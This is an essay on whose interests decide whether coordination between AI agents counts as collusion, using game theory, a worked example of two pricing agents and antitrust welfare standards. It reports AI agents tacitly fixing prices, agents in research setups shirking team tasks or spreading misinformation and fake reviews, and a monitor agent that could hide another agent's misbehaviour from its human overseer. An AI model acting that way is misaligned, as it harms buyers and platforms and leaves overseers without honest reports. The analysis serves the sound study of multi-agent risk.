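# Whose interests decide whether coordination between AI agents counts as collusion

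## How coordination can help its members and hurt outsiders

Collusion between AI agents is coordination that wrongs somebody outside the group. Coordination is a neutral term for two or more agents fitting their choices to one another, with or without communicating. Almost any coordination leaves some people better off and others worse off, so anyone who calls it collusion has judged, often without saying so, which of the losers have a complaint that counts. Competition authorities usually start with customers, while AI safety researchers more often worry about the people who supervise the agents. Workers, rival firms, bystanders and people not yet born might also count, though the reasons differ for each group.

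### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is software that acts, unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe such agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to pursue the goals of human principals. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. These terms predate computers. For example, a homeowner is the principal of the estate agent who sells the house.

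Agents of different principals meet because their principals already do business with each other. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a small trial of this called *Project Deal*. In December 2025 it opened a classified-ads marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. According to NDTV, Claude first interviewed every volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic wrote each volunteer's answers into their agent's instructions, and the agents then haggled for a week. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

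Firms have more at stake than employees swapping belongings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is about agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and bargain over supply contracts. Once a firm authorises such an agent, the agent's offers and concessions determine the contract's terms and how much each side gains. A firm can also use agents to bargain with more suppliers than its staff could negotiate with individually, which spreads both the gains and any systematic errors across many transactions. In the markets that *Diagon* (2026) simulates, agents hire each other. One agent posts a task such as coding or data retrieval, another does the work, and the first judges the result and pays.

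In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make dealings of this kind normal, and they identify three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite shared goals, and conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. The foundation describes the third, collusion, as "undesirable cooperation in contexts like markets". Colluding agents cooperate successfully, so someone else must find their cooperation undesirable, but the description doesn't specify who.

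### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed similar puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, police have arrested two people for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor firearms offence.

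In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) assigns points to the outcomes of a game with this structure. Higher scores are better, and the first prisoner's score is listed first.

| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First prisoner confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first gets 5 points for confessing and 3 for staying silent. If the second confesses, the first gets 1 point for confessing and 0 for staying silent. The first prisoner does better by confessing either way, and the same reasoning applies to the second. So both confess and get 1 point each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed silent.

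Pettit argues in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* that the dilemma requires neither separate cells nor selfish prisoners. If the prisoners can talk and promise each other silence, each still does better by breaking the promise, unless talking changes the payoffs, for instance because a prisoner minds being a liar. If each prisoner cares only about the other, the prosecutor can offer to shorten the partner's sentence in return for a confession, and both confess out of kindness. The dilemma does require the two to have different goals. An AI agent with no interests of its own can therefore face the dilemma just by working faithfully for its principal while the other agent works for someone else.

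### The people missing from the table

In the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists call silence "cooperate" and confession "defect", labels that make sense from the prisoners' point of view. But in Pettit's version, the district attorney lacks the evidence to convict and sets up the dilemma to get two confessions. If the prisoners cooperate, they defeat her and the public she works for.

Pettit defines the prisoner's dilemma partly by the fact that both prisoners confessing is worse for some and better for none than both staying silent. That is true only if one counts just the prisoners. The district attorney is better off if both confess, and so is the public if the prisoners are guilty. If they are innocent, the public gets two false confessions and no benefit. Whether the prisoners' silence wrongs anybody therefore depends on whether they are guilty, which the payoffs don't include.

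The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a second example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both would be happier if they swapped than if both kept their caps. A swap harms no one else. Bill and Rose rank the outcomes in the same order as the bank robbers do, so we can't distinguish a fair trade from a conspiracy by the two players' payoffs alone. The difference is in the effect on third parties, meaning anyone who is affected by the coordination but takes no part in it.

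Much of *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, explains how norms help people out of prisoner's dilemmas, for example by pressing them to pay their taxes or keep their promises. But she also holds that norms or law should sometimes keep people in a dilemma, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book. The example is antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States. Firms would be better off if they could trust each other to keep prices high, and the law works to keep that trust from forming. This protects buyers in roughly the way that the district attorney's offer to the prisoners protects the public.

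Axelrod, whose book explains how cooperation can emerge and last among self-interested players, has the same reservation. He points out that most corruption is cooperation that the participants welcome and everyone else does not, and that reformers can apply his theory in reverse to prevent it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise warns that skill at cooperating can harm people outside the cooperating group, citing dark-web reputation systems that let criminals trust one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of getting AI agents to cooperate, and advises caution in using its results because agents may cooperate while disregarding everyone else's interests.

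### A market with two pricing agents

The worry that coordination hurts outsiders has its longest history in pricing. Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* uses the example of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which together do best if both charge a high price. A hypothetical market shows who gains, who loses, and by how much.

Two firms sell the same product, and each lets an AI agent set its price. Each day, about a hundred buyers want one unit each. The keenest will pay nearly 100, the next a little less, and so on down to almost nothing, so the number of units sold is 100 minus the price. Each unit costs 20 to supply, including an ordinary return on the owners' money, so "profit" means whatever the firms earn beyond that return.

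Suppose first that both agents charge 60. Buyers take 40 units, and the agents make 40 on each, for a total profit of 1,600, or 800 apiece. If one agent drops its price to 59, it gets all the buyers, who now take 41 units. It makes 39 on each and earns 1,599, almost twice what it had, while its rival earns nothing. The rival then has the same reason to drop to 58. The undercutting continues until the price reaches 20, where buyers take 80 units and neither agent makes a profit.

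Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have been willing to pay for their purchases minus what they paid. At a price of 20, the 80 buyers' gains range from nearly 80 down to zero and average 40, so consumer surplus is 3,200. At a price of 60, there are 40 buyers, whose gains range from nearly 40 down to zero and average 20, so consumer surplus is 800. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the sellers' profit.

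| | Agents compete | Agents coordinate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Profit of both firms | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| Total surplus | 3,200 | 2,400 | −800 |

Profit is (price − 20) × (100 − price), which is largest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. Two agents that serve their principals as well as they jointly can will therefore settle on that price.

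The buyers lose 2,400 in total. Forty of them still buy and pay 40 more each, which transfers 1,600 to the firms. The other forty, who valued the product at between 20 and 60, now go without. They lose 800 between them, which no one receives. Economists call this 800 deadweight loss.

### How two agents can arrive at the same price

The agents, or the people behind them, might make an express agreement by exchanging messages and settling on a price of 60. By Pettit's argument, the messages alone would not keep the price at 60. Each agent could still earn 1,599 by charging 59, so something else has to make undercutting unattractive.

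Repeated interaction can make it worthwhile for agents to keep prices high. Axelrod studies players who meet again and again and can communicate only through their moves. He measures how much the future matters by a number *w*, the worth of the next round as a fraction of the present one. Suppose each agent charges 60 until the other undercuts it, then charges 20 for good. An agent that holds its price earns 800 now, 800*w* in the next round, 800*w*² in the one after, and so on, for a total of 800/(1 − *w*). An agent that undercuts earns 1,599 once and nothing afterwards. Holding is worth 8,000 when *w* is 0.9, and it earns more than undercutting whenever *w* is above about one half.

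The agents can make that calculation without communicating. One can raise its price to 60 and wait, and the other, which watches the first and can foresee the price war, follows. This is tacit coordination, which agents reach by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement. In Axelrod's business example, a firm with one major competitor similarly charges a high price, expecting the competitor to do the same, at the consumer's expense. He also observes that frequent meetings make the next round matter more, and software that resets its prices many times a day meets its rivals very often. Tacit coordination is also easier when there are few rivals. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a section of an economics textbook, uses the asphalt trade to show that a firm can have few rivals even in a crowded industry. Thousands of firms make asphalt, but it has to stay hot and is expensive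 to move, so a plant can serve only customers within an hour or so, and in the countryside the same few sellers keep meeting.

People disagree about whether tacit coordination counts as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) finds explicit, tacit and secret versions among the many definitions in use. The buyers in the example pay 60 whether the coordination is tacit or expressly agreed, and the threat of a price war keeps the price there in both cases. If express agreement is worse, the reason must be something other than the buyers' losses.

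Two agents can also arrive at the same price independently, which is not coordination. Suppose the cost of supplying a unit rises from 20 to 60. Two agents in full competition will now both charge 60, and an observer who sees only the prices cannot tell this market from the one in which they coordinate. Coordination is even harder to identify when the agents run on the same underlying model, since two copies with similar data may compute the same price without observing each other.

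The rise in cost also shows that the size of a loss does little to establish collusion. Buyers lose 2,400, just as they did when the agents coordinated, but the firms gain nothing, so the total loss is greater even though no one has colluded. An action isn't necessarily collusion just because someone else loses by it, either. The agent that cut its price to 59 cost the rival firm 800, and most people would call that competition and approve.

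People do not always call coordination collusion, even when it is deliberate and harms someone else's interests. Axelrod describes how small units in the trenches of the First World War that faced each other for long periods often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against orders from their own high commands. A general could fairly have called this collusion with the enemy. Most people who read about it now side with the soldiers, presumably because they care about the soldiers' lives and little about the generals' plans.

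In the market example, people usually sympathize with the buyers. The two agents have done what their principals wanted, and compared with competition, the principals are 1,600 better off and the buyers 2,400 worse off. Why does the buyers' loss, rather than the principals' gain, determine whether we call the conduct collusion?

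## Rival definitions of collusion and the people they protect

Most definitions of collusion assume, without argument, whose interests matter. Researchers who study groups of AI agents have defined collusion by whom it harms, by what the system's designer intended, by an outside operator's judgment, by secrecy, and simply by disapproval. A secret price-fixing ring meets nearly all of these definitions. Less typical cases meet some but not others, which shows whom each definition protects.

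Most people would probably call only the third of these four cases collusion. In the first, friends secretly plan a surprise party for a woman who will enjoy it. In the second, two of a town's three bakers go into partnership, share an oven, sell better bread for less, and take most of the third baker's customers. In the third, two firms agree on a high price and announce the agreement to everyone. In the fourth, a monitor, which is an agent that watches other agents and reports to whoever oversees them, catches an agent misbehaving and tells a human, who shuts that agent down.

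### Colluders and victims

In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) base their definition on the people who lose. Aaron Rose, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who restate the definition in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, say that people commonly take collusion to have three parts: a secret agreement to break the rules, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the third, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents are secretive and because they don't want to assume that artificial systems intend anything.

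The setting is a game in which several players act over a number of stages, and each sees only part of what is going on. A player's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, given what it has seen so far. A joint policy lists one policy for every player. The definition compares two joint policies: π′, the one under suspicion, and π, the one to compare it with. C is the set of colluders, of whom there must be at least two. V is the set of victims, with at least one member, and nobody belongs to both sets. Uᵢ(π) stands for the payoff of player i when everyone follows π. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for C against V, if both of these hold:

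- Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C
- Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V

In words, every colluder gains and every victim loses. The collusion is strong if π and π′ are also Nash equilibria, meaning no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

In the market with two pricing agents, let π be the joint policy in which both agents always charge 20, and π′ the one in which both charge 60 and threaten a price war. Moving from π to π′ raises each firm's daily profit from 0 to 800 and cuts the buyers' surplus from 3,200 to 800, so π′ is weakly collusive against the buyers. It is also strongly collusive if the agents meet every day and care enough about the future, because then neither gains by undercutting. If they set a price only once, either could earn 1,599 by charging 59, so the collusion is only weak.

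However, the definition protects only the people whom the modeller includes as players. If an economist models only the two firms and treats the buyers as a demand curve, the game has nobody for the firms to collude against.

This definition also covers the bakers' partnership, which is weakly collusive against the third baker because the two partners gain and she loses. The same is true of almost any successful business with two owners and a rival. If the misbehaving agent's payoff counts, the monitor's report is collusion too, because the human and the monitor both do better than if the monitor had kept quiet, and the agent does worse. Whether an AI agent can have a complaint of its own is a separate question, but few people would say that a monitor colluded by doing its job.

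### The designer and the operator

Another approach measures harm against what somebody wanted the agents to do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that share a task, and defines collusion as coordination by some of the agents to steer the team away from the objective its designer set. In one setting, where the task was a list of classroom chores, the researchers prompted some agents to pursue a private goal. One of these agents suggested to its partner that they leave the heavy poster work to the others while it pranked the teacher.

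Let F measure how well an outcome meets the designer's objective, and let Δ be some positive threshold. In simplified notation, a group of agents is Δ-collusive if

F(normal outcome) − F(outcome with the group's choices) ≥ Δ

In theory, the normal outcome is the best one possible. Real agents seldom achieve that, so Nakamura and colleagues use the outcome the same system produces when no agents collude as the basis for comparison. The formula alone cannot distinguish sabotage from incompetence, because two incompetent agents may lower F as much as two saboteurs. The definition has to rely on the requirement that the agents coordinate to steer the outcome to tell them apart.

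*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also defines collusion as a departure from the system designer's intended rules, but adds that the agents must coordinate secretly and benefit at others' expense. The paper's simulations show that "the designer" can be ambiguous. In them, groups of malicious agents on a simulated online platform spread misinformation or help fraudulent sellers with fake reviews. These agents do exactly what their makers want but break the platform's rules, so the definition protects the platform's designer.

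This approach works well for the monitor, which does what its designer built it for when it reports misbehaviour and colludes when it agrees to keep quiet. It works less well where no one designed the system. If lawmakers count as the designers of a market, the bakers aren't colluding, but the price-fixers are wherever price-fixing is illegal. If the relevant designer is instead a software company that built both firms' pricing agents to maximise their combined earnings, agents that settle on a price of 60 are doing what they were designed to do. Under this definition they aren't colluding, however much buyers lose.

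Rose and colleagues want a definition that can include harm to outsiders without needing to know what any agent wants. They object that Foxabbott and colleagues reintroduce intention by using payoff functions, which ascribe aims to each agent. It isn't clear that language models have coherent and consistent aims, and using Nash equilibria also assumes that they pursue those aims rationally. Fixed lists of colluders and victims are awkward too, since an agent may change roles during a game. The agents' own gains may also not matter. Rose and colleagues mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agent ended up worse off or obviously better off, and what mattered was the harm to Hugging Face.

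Rose and colleagues drop payoffs and instead sort the agents' actions into harmful and harmless ones. An external party, such as the operator of the agents' platform, decides which actions are harmful. Two or more agents collude if they communicate with each other and the communication leads all of them to take a harmful action. Communication includes sending messages through intermediaries and watching what the others have done, so tacit price coordination can count as collusion. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the messages. Checking this means rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible, so they settle for a correlation between the communication and the harm.

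This avoids speculation about the welfare of machines, but it leaves the whole moral question to whoever does the sorting. Rose and colleagues name the platform operator as the judge in general, and OpenAI and Hugging Face in the case of the attack. An injured company and an operator won't always agree. An online marketplace owner who takes a percentage of the sellers' profits might see no harm in a price of 60, so this definition protects buyers only if the operator cares about them.

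### Secrecy and disapproval

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) says that collusion has no universal definition, but that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. It adds that most of the classic examples also break some law, rule or ethical standard.

Secrecy is an attractive test for collusion because an observer can often establish it without taking sides. Agents that divide up a large programming job look like colleagues if they will tell anyone who asks how they did it, but like conspirators if they take care to hide the messages in which they arranged it. However, a definition based on secrecy alone would also count friends planning a surprise party as colluders. Adding "at the expense of others" excludes the friends, but then somebody has to decide whose losses count.

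Open price-fixing is a harder test, and British lawmakers gave openness some weight when they revised the criminal cartel offence. According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, Parliament removed the requirement of dishonesty and introduced exceptions for people who disclosed their arrangements. Under *Part 6 Cartel offence* of the amended Enterprise Act 2002, individuals committed no offence if customers would get the relevant information before agreeing to buy, or if the parties would publish it before putting the arrangement into effect. To count as publication, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Enterprise Act 2002 (Publishing of Relevant Information under section 188A) Order 2014* required only one advertisement in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette, which are official journals of public notices that few shoppers read. The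 exceptions covered only the criminal liability of individuals, so firms that fix prices openly still break the general ban on such agreements.

Disclosure helps customers who can respond to it, for instance by buying from somebody else. The market with two pricing agents has no other sellers, so buyers lose 2,400 whether or not they have read the Gazette. A definition of collusion based on secrecy therefore mainly protects people who can act on the information.

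A secrecy test is not entirely neutral either, because anyone who applies it must decide who ought to know about the arrangement. The British exceptions mention customers and, for rigged bids, the person who invites the bids. A defence also protected individuals who did not intend to conceal the arrangement from customers or the competition regulator. Neither the exceptions nor the defence mentions suppliers.

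The monitor example shows why it matters whose interests a definition protects. Suppose the monitor and the human agree not to tell the agent that the monitor is reporting on it. That is a secret arrangement at the agent's expense, so it seems to be collusion, and so does the work of every undercover inspector. A natural answer is that the agent isn't entitled to be told. On that answer, secrecy matters only when it keeps something from a party entitled to know it. Dentith and Orr (2018), in *Secrecy and Conspiracy*, raise a related doubt about conspiracy, which is even more closely tied to secrecy than collusion is. They accept that conspirators typically commit to keeping secrets once a plan is under way, but argue that it is not obvious that conspiracies must be secret from the start.

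The broadest definition of collusion depends only on whether the cooperation is wanted. Hammond and colleagues describe the usual meaning of the word, but for their own purposes they define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* page, which describes research it would like to fund, uses "undesired cooperation", and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use nearly the same words in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. The breadth is partly deliberate. In the classic examples, selfish parties have a reason to compete but cooperate instead, and gain at a third party's expense. Hammond and colleagues also want to cover agents whose interests coincide from the start and who work together on something that nobody should want them to do.

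"Unwanted" is a usable word for a foundation choosing research projects, since its readers will mostly agree about what they don't want. It is a poor standard for blame because the people affected can disagree, as when the third baker objects to a partnership that her former customers want. Idowu and colleagues themselves warn that the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial coordination depends on context.

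| Definition | Surprise party | Bakers' partnership | Open price-fixing | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent's payoff counts |
| Designer | There is no designer | No, if lawmakers are the designers | Yes, if lawmakers are the designers and forbid it | No |
| Operator | No, unless the operator objects | Up to the operator | Up to the operator | No, unless the operator objects |
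| Secrecy | Yes | No | No | Only if the agent doesn't know |
| Disapproval | Not if the guest is pleased | The third baker would say yes | The buyers would say yes | The agent might say yes |

None of the definitions in the table matches ordinary usage on its own. Those based on a designer or an operator come closest, provided the designer or operator already has sensible views about whose losses matter.

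### How the baseline chooses the victim

A baseline is the situation we compare an outcome with when we say it made somebody worse off. In the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, the baseline is π, and changing it can reverse the result. Suppose the two agents have charged 60 for years, and we take that as the baseline. If they go back to charging 20, the buyers gain 2,400 and each firm loses 800. There are at least two buyers, so they meet the condition for colluders, and the firms meet the condition for victims. Under this definition, the return to competition is weakly collusive for the buyers against the firms.

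This holds beyond the example. Swapping π and π′ reverses both inequalities, so colluders and victims switch roles, as long as there were at least two victims. The test for strong collusion doesn't prevent this, because it requires both joint policies to be equilibria and is therefore the same in either direction. The formula also doesn't require the colluders to be the ones who changed their behavior. Nobody would seriously accuse the buyers of collusion, but we rule out that accusation by taking competition as the baseline, and the formula gives no reason to do so.

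The designer's objective plays the same role in Nakamura and colleagues' definition. They apply their formula to teams, not markets, but we can easily apply it to the two pricing agents, taking competition as the normal outcome and trying three different choices of F.

| What F measures | Agents compete | Agents coordinate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of both firms | 0 | 1,600 | −1,600 |
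| Total surplus | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 | 2,400 |

The agents' conduct is the same in all three rows, but the shortfall depends on the designer's objective. If the objective is profit, the shortfall is negative, meaning the agents have improved on normal operation. If it is consumer surplus, the shortfall is 2,400. If it is total surplus, the shortfall is 800, because the firms' gain offsets two thirds of the buyers' loss. With a threshold Δ of 1,000, coordination at a price of 60 is therefore collusion only for a designer whose objective is consumer surplus.

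A neutral baseline is hard to find. Using the situation before the coordination began favours whoever was doing well at the time, including members of an old cartel. Economists often use what would have happened without the coordination instead. That seems fairer and gives sensible results in simple cases, but it can also give strange ones. Suppose that without the high price one firm would have gone bankrupt, and the survivor would then have charged 60 on its own. Compared with that, the buyers lose nothing from the agents' coordination.

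It is also hard to decide which coordination to imagine away when judging who was harmed. A monitor that catches an agent misbehaving in effect cooperates with the human if it reports the agent, and with the agent if it keeps quiet. Compared with silence, a report harms the agent, which would otherwise have escaped, but compared with an honest report, silence harms the human, who would otherwise have learned the truth. Both comparisons are accurate, and neither shows which baseline to use.

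### Is collusion just cooperation that somebody dislikes?

These difficulties suggest a sceptical argument about the word "collusion", which runs as follows:

1. Coordination is collusion only if it is against somebody.
2. Almost any coordination leaves somebody worse off than some alternative would have, and that person can claim to be its victim.
3. No neutral fact makes one of these losers the real victim.
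4. So when people call coordination collusion, they pick the victim by taking a side.

The sceptic concludes that collusion is just cooperation the speaker doesn't like. On this view, "collusion" is like "weed": weeds share no botanical feature, because a weed is any plant the gardener wants to get rid of.

The first premise is reasonable but disputable. Two clerks who agree to skip a pointless form might be colluding, even if nobody suffers. Such cases don't weaken the argument, since disapproval explains why we'd call them collusion better than harm to a victim does. The second premise is hard to deny once we consider the points of view of the third baker and the misbehaving agent.

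The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One reason to accept it is that a conspiracy can have the same payoff structure as a fair trade, and changing the baseline turns colluders into victims. Another is that agents that have learned to divide a large job among themselves have learned much of what they would need to work together against the people who assigned it.

Nandi and Eliott (2025) offer some support in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, which addresses a related question. They compare the behaviour of groups of agents to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, because observers may describe the same behaviour as coordination or as cooperation. But they also complain that people misread coordination as cooperation, and then credit the agents with shared intentions or good morals that they don't have. Calling this a misreading implies that there is a better reading,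 so the paper offers little support for the view that the choice is merely a matter of sides.

The problem with the third premise is the phrase "neutral fact". Payoffs, the number of agents and the messages they exchange don't identify the victim, but other facts can, such as who promised what to whom, who relies on whom, and what the law allows. Similarly, a list of who gained and who lost a bicycle doesn't show whether there was a theft, because a sale can produce the same list. One has to know whose bicycle it was. Ownership depends on social rules that people can dispute, but not on how the speaker feels about the thief.

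People also use "collusion" for cooperation that they liked. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating their prices for years. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel, as Idowu and colleagues recount. MAN presumably didn't object to the cartel while profiting from it, but could still recognise it as the kind of arrangement the authorities meant by the word.

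A sceptic can answer that the law protects buyers and that MAN was using the legal term. This is fair, but it gives up the original conclusion. If the interests that the law protects determine what counts as collusion, then individual speakers can be wrong about it, and the third baker is wrong if she thinks her competitors colluded by sharing an oven. This still leaves open whether there are good reasons for the law to protect buyers.

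### Losses that someone had a right to avoid

The secrecy reply to the sceptic is that the colluders are the ones who hide something. This works for many cases, but it needs a list of people who ought to know, and "ought" can't mean only that the speaker would like them to. A more direct reply is that a loss counts only if the loser had a right to what they would otherwise have had, so coordination is collusion when it deprives outsiders of something they were entitled to expect.

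That explains why the third baker has no complaint against the partners. She is worse off than she was, but she had no right to her customers, who may buy bread wherever they like. She would have a complaint if the partners had spread lies about her flour. The reply also explains why the monitor's silence is collusion and its reporting isn't, even though each leaves somebody worse off. The human relies on the monitor for honest reports and has a right to them, while the misbehaving agent has no right to go unreported. The woman with the surprise party may have some right to know what her friends are doing, but she would hardly insist on it.

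The buyers' claim is less straightforward. They can't have a right to a price of 20, because if the cost of supplying a unit rose to 60, they would lose the same 2,400 and no one would have wronged them. Any right they have must concern how the price is set. It might be a right to have firms that present themselves as competitors set their prices separately. Two agents that coordinate to keep the price at 60 would then violate that right, while firms that charge 60 because of their costs would not. This fits ordinary judgments well and explains why prices alone can't show whether there was collusion.

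But saying that buyers have this right because collusion is wrong, and that collusion is wrong because it violates the right, would be circular. The right needs independent support, which might come from the benefits of competition, from what sellers lead buyers to believe, or from a law that deserves obedience for other reasons. These sources can support different entitlements. If a town's guild had allotted each baker a share of the trade, the third baker could say that the partnership took something she was entitled to, even though her loss would be the same as before.

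The sceptic can therefore make the same argument about rights. People disagree about rights just as they disagree about victims, so what someone says about rights also reflects whose side they are on. If that is correct, it applies equally to theft, fraud and breach of promise, and collusion is not especially arbitrary. Otherwise, some answers to disputes about collusion are better than others, although nobody can find the better ones by looking at payoffs.

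Either way, under the entitlement reply, a complainant has to show more than a loss, since the third baker and the misbehaving agent can show that too. The buyers who pay 60 have to explain why they were entitled to have the two firms set their prices independently.

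## Consumers and the prices they pay

The usual reply on the buyers' behalf is that competition exists for their benefit. In law, a theory of harm is an account of how conduct injures someone the law protects, and in price-fixing cases it is nearly always that customers pay more or go without. If the reply is right, buyers can insist that the two firms set prices separately because this keeps prices down. Their claim then depends on results, which economists can measure in two ways that may give different answers.

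### Consumer surplus or total surplus

Under a consumer welfare standard, a judge asks whether buyers end up worse off, and under a total welfare standard, whether total surplus falls. The two pricing agents that charge 60 instead of the competitive price of 20 fail both tests. But total surplus falls only because forty people stop buying. The other forty pay three times the competitive price, and a total welfare standard does not count the 1,600 they overpay as a loss because it goes to the firms.

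Software with detailed data about customers could widen the gap. Suppose the agents could work out the most each person would pay and charge exactly that. They would sell to all 80 people who value the product at more than 20, and total surplus would be 3,200, the same as under competition. The firms would get all of it and consumer surplus would fall to zero, but a total welfare standard would give no reason to object.

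The economist Oliver Williamson asked in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (1968) how to judge a merger that both raises prices and cuts costs. The savings apply to every unit the merged firm still makes, whereas deadweight loss arises only on the sales it loses, so a small saving per unit can outweigh the deadweight loss from a noticeable price rise. Suppose a deal raises the price in the example from 20 to 22, and two of the 80 buyers drop out, causing a deadweight loss of 2. If the deal also saves 0.03 on each of the remaining 78 units, the total saving is 2.34, so total surplus rises even though buyers lose 158.

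The conflict is starker when the savings are large. Suppose coordination also lets the two firms share a plant, which cuts the cost of a unit from 20 to 0. The price that maximises their joint profit is then 50, halfway between 0 and 100.

| | Compete, unit cost 20 | Coordinate, unit cost 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Units sold | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 1,250 | −1,950 |
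| Profit of both firms | 0 | 2,500 | +2,500 |
| Total surplus | 3,200 | 3,750 | +550 |

A judge should allow this arrangement if the standard is total surplus but forbid it if the standard is consumer surplus. Total surplus rises whenever coordination brings the unit cost below about 7.6. Buyers lose however low the unit cost falls, because the joint price never drops below 50.

The table leaves out the case where the firms share the plant and still compete on price. The price would then fall to 0 and buyers would have a surplus of 5,000, more than everyone together gets in either column. But the firms would earn nothing from the plant and might not build it. Anyone who defends the high price therefore has to show that the saving depends on it. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty sets a similar test for agreements between firms. The restriction must be indispensable to the improvement, and consumers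 must get "a fair share of the resulting benefit". The shared plant with the high price fails the second condition because buyers are worse off.

A cartel that only fixes prices can't claim savings from shared production, so people on both sides of this debate condemn it. The choice of standard matters more for agents that coordinate on production or deliveries as well as price. It mattered in Canada, where the law once let efficiencies save a harmful merger. In *Superior Propane*, the Competition Tribunal found in 2000 that a merger of two propane suppliers would save about 29 million Canadian dollars a year, cause a deadweight loss of about 3 million, and move about 40 million from customers to the company. The Tribunal allowed the merger, and did so again after an appeal over how to treat the 40 million. Parliament repealed the efficiencies defence in 2023.

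In the United States, both standards have been called "consumer welfare". Robert Bork, a law professor who later became a judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law should pursue only consumer welfare, by which he meant roughly total surplus. He reasoned that the owners of firms are consumers too, so the 1,600 that moves from buyers to owners passes from one group of consumers to another. A year later the Supreme Court borrowed his phrase in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, a case about people who had bought hearing aids at allegedly fixed prices. The Court held that paying too much was an injury they could sue over, which is hard to reconcile with Bork's definition.

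### Reasons to put buyers first

In *Question: What Is the Real and Proper Antitrust Welfare Standard?*, Steven Salop (2010) defends what he calls the true consumer welfare standard, which counts only the welfare of buyers. He points out that people who prefer total surplus would also have to count the profits of rival firms. They might then have to block conduct that lowers prices if it costs competitors more than it saves customers. Few of Bork's followers would accept that, since they usually complain that antitrust law protects competitors too much.

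Herbert Hovenkamp's defence is more practical. In *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019), he describes the aim as the highest output, and so the lowest prices, that sustainable competition allows. A court can often tell whether output rose or fell, but weighing savings against losses is much harder. In the shared-plant example, a judge who uses total surplus has to know whether the unit cost fell to 7, which would justify the deal, or only to 8, which would not. The firms know their costs and have an incentive to exaggerate the saving. In *Contested Mergers and Equilibrium Antitrust Policy* (1993), David Besanko and Daniel Spulber showed that when firms know more about their costs than the authority does, even an authority that cares only about total surplus can do better by giving consumers extra weight. The extra weight discourages firms from proposing bad mergers.

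Richard Posner also argued in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975) that the money transferred from buyers to firms may be wasted, because firms will spend money to win and keep monopoly profits. If the two firms in the example spent 1,600 on lobbying and on watching each other for cheating, the whole 2,400 that buyers lose would be waste.

These arguments support a consumer standard as a means to something else. Salop's opponents ask why a buyer's dollar should count for more than a shareholder's. The obvious answer is that shareholders are richer on average. Louis Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, replies that taxes and benefits deal with inequality better, because they can depend on a person's income, while a rule about prices helps whoever buys the product. Someone who buys a yacht from a company owned by a teachers' pension fund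 gets the same protection as someone who buys bread.

I think Kaplow is right about inequality, but buyers who complain of price-fixing don't usually complain that the firms' owners are rich.

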